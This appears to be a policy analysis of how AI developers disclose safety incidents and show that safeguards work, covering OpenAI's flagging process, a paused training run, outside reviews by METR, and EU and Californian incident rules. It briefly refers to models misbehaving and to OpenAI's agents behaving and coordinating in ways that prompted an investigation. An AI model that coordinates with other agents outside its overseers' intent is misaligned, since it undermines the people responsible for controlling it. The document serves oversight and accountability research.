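Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe an OpenAI process that lets any employee flag suspected misbehaviour by a model. The company aims to publish ready cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if the company overrules them. This process should help outsiders count incidents, although reports from before and after September 2026 will not be comparable without adjustment.

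The conditions for resuming paused work are a good place to require evidence that a safeguard works, because the operator has not yet restored the exposure. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed each research workload separately and gave safety work priority in moving to the new environments. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs tested the model's behaviour and the safeguards. This is better than restarting everything and waiting to see whether something goes wrong. But in August OpenAI did not publish a failure rate or a number of successful tests that would end the hold, so outsiders could not tell whether the evidence had met a standard set beforehand.

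OpenAI told reporters that its August safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company had also concluded that its unreleased Astra model posed a critical cybersecurity risk. To the extent that the safeguards were not a reaction to the Hugging Face incident, regression to the mean is a smaller concern, and the risk without them may be rising.

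Outside reviewers can help by checking the definition of an incident, the search for incidents and the comparison, as well as the conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, found its fourth incident while assembling records for METR. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents covered how they had behaved and coordinated, not whether the repairs later worked. To judge whether repairs worked, a reviewer would need the exposure figures, the failed tests and the right to publish unwelcome findings. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined included a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

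### What European and Californian rules require

European and Californian law both require developers to deal with serious incidents, but neither sets a statistical standard for showing that a corrective measure worked. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. OpenAI says that, under the accompanying Code of Practice, it updates its report on a model if a serious incident undermines the case for accepting the model's risks, and draws up a remediation plan if it finds that it has not followed its framework. A developer could meet these duties by explaining a repair well, without estimating how many incidents it prevented.

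The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine. Article 72 requires providers to monitor performance after release, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined public accounts of 480 incidents and found no sign of such monitoring in 77.1% of them. This figure does not measure lawbreaking, because the duties were not yet in force when the incidents happened and companies may monitor without telling the press.

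The same study found evidence of full or partial compliance with Article 72 in 87.5% of incidents that organisations had detected themselves, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that only 24 incidents fall into the first group and that well-run organisations may be more likely to monitor. Their test for compliance also partly depended on how an incident came to light, so some of the gap follows from the definition. The result does not show that monitoring prevents incidents. A quiet period after many of these incidents would not show this either, because in 57.5% of them the system was eventually recalled, suspended or removed, which reduces its exposure.

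California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises to measure a safeguard's effect by a fixed date therefore faces more legal risk than one that promises to review the safeguard as appropriate, which may discourage companies from making precise plans.

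*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law leaves developers to design their own safeguards and gives government bodies a role in verifying claims about how well those safeguards work. Verification would be much easier if the developer had recorded its comparison, exposure and removal criteria when it installed the safeguard. Otherwise, an official who has only a description of the repair and a count of zero incidents a year later would have to reconstruct them from logs that may no longer exist.
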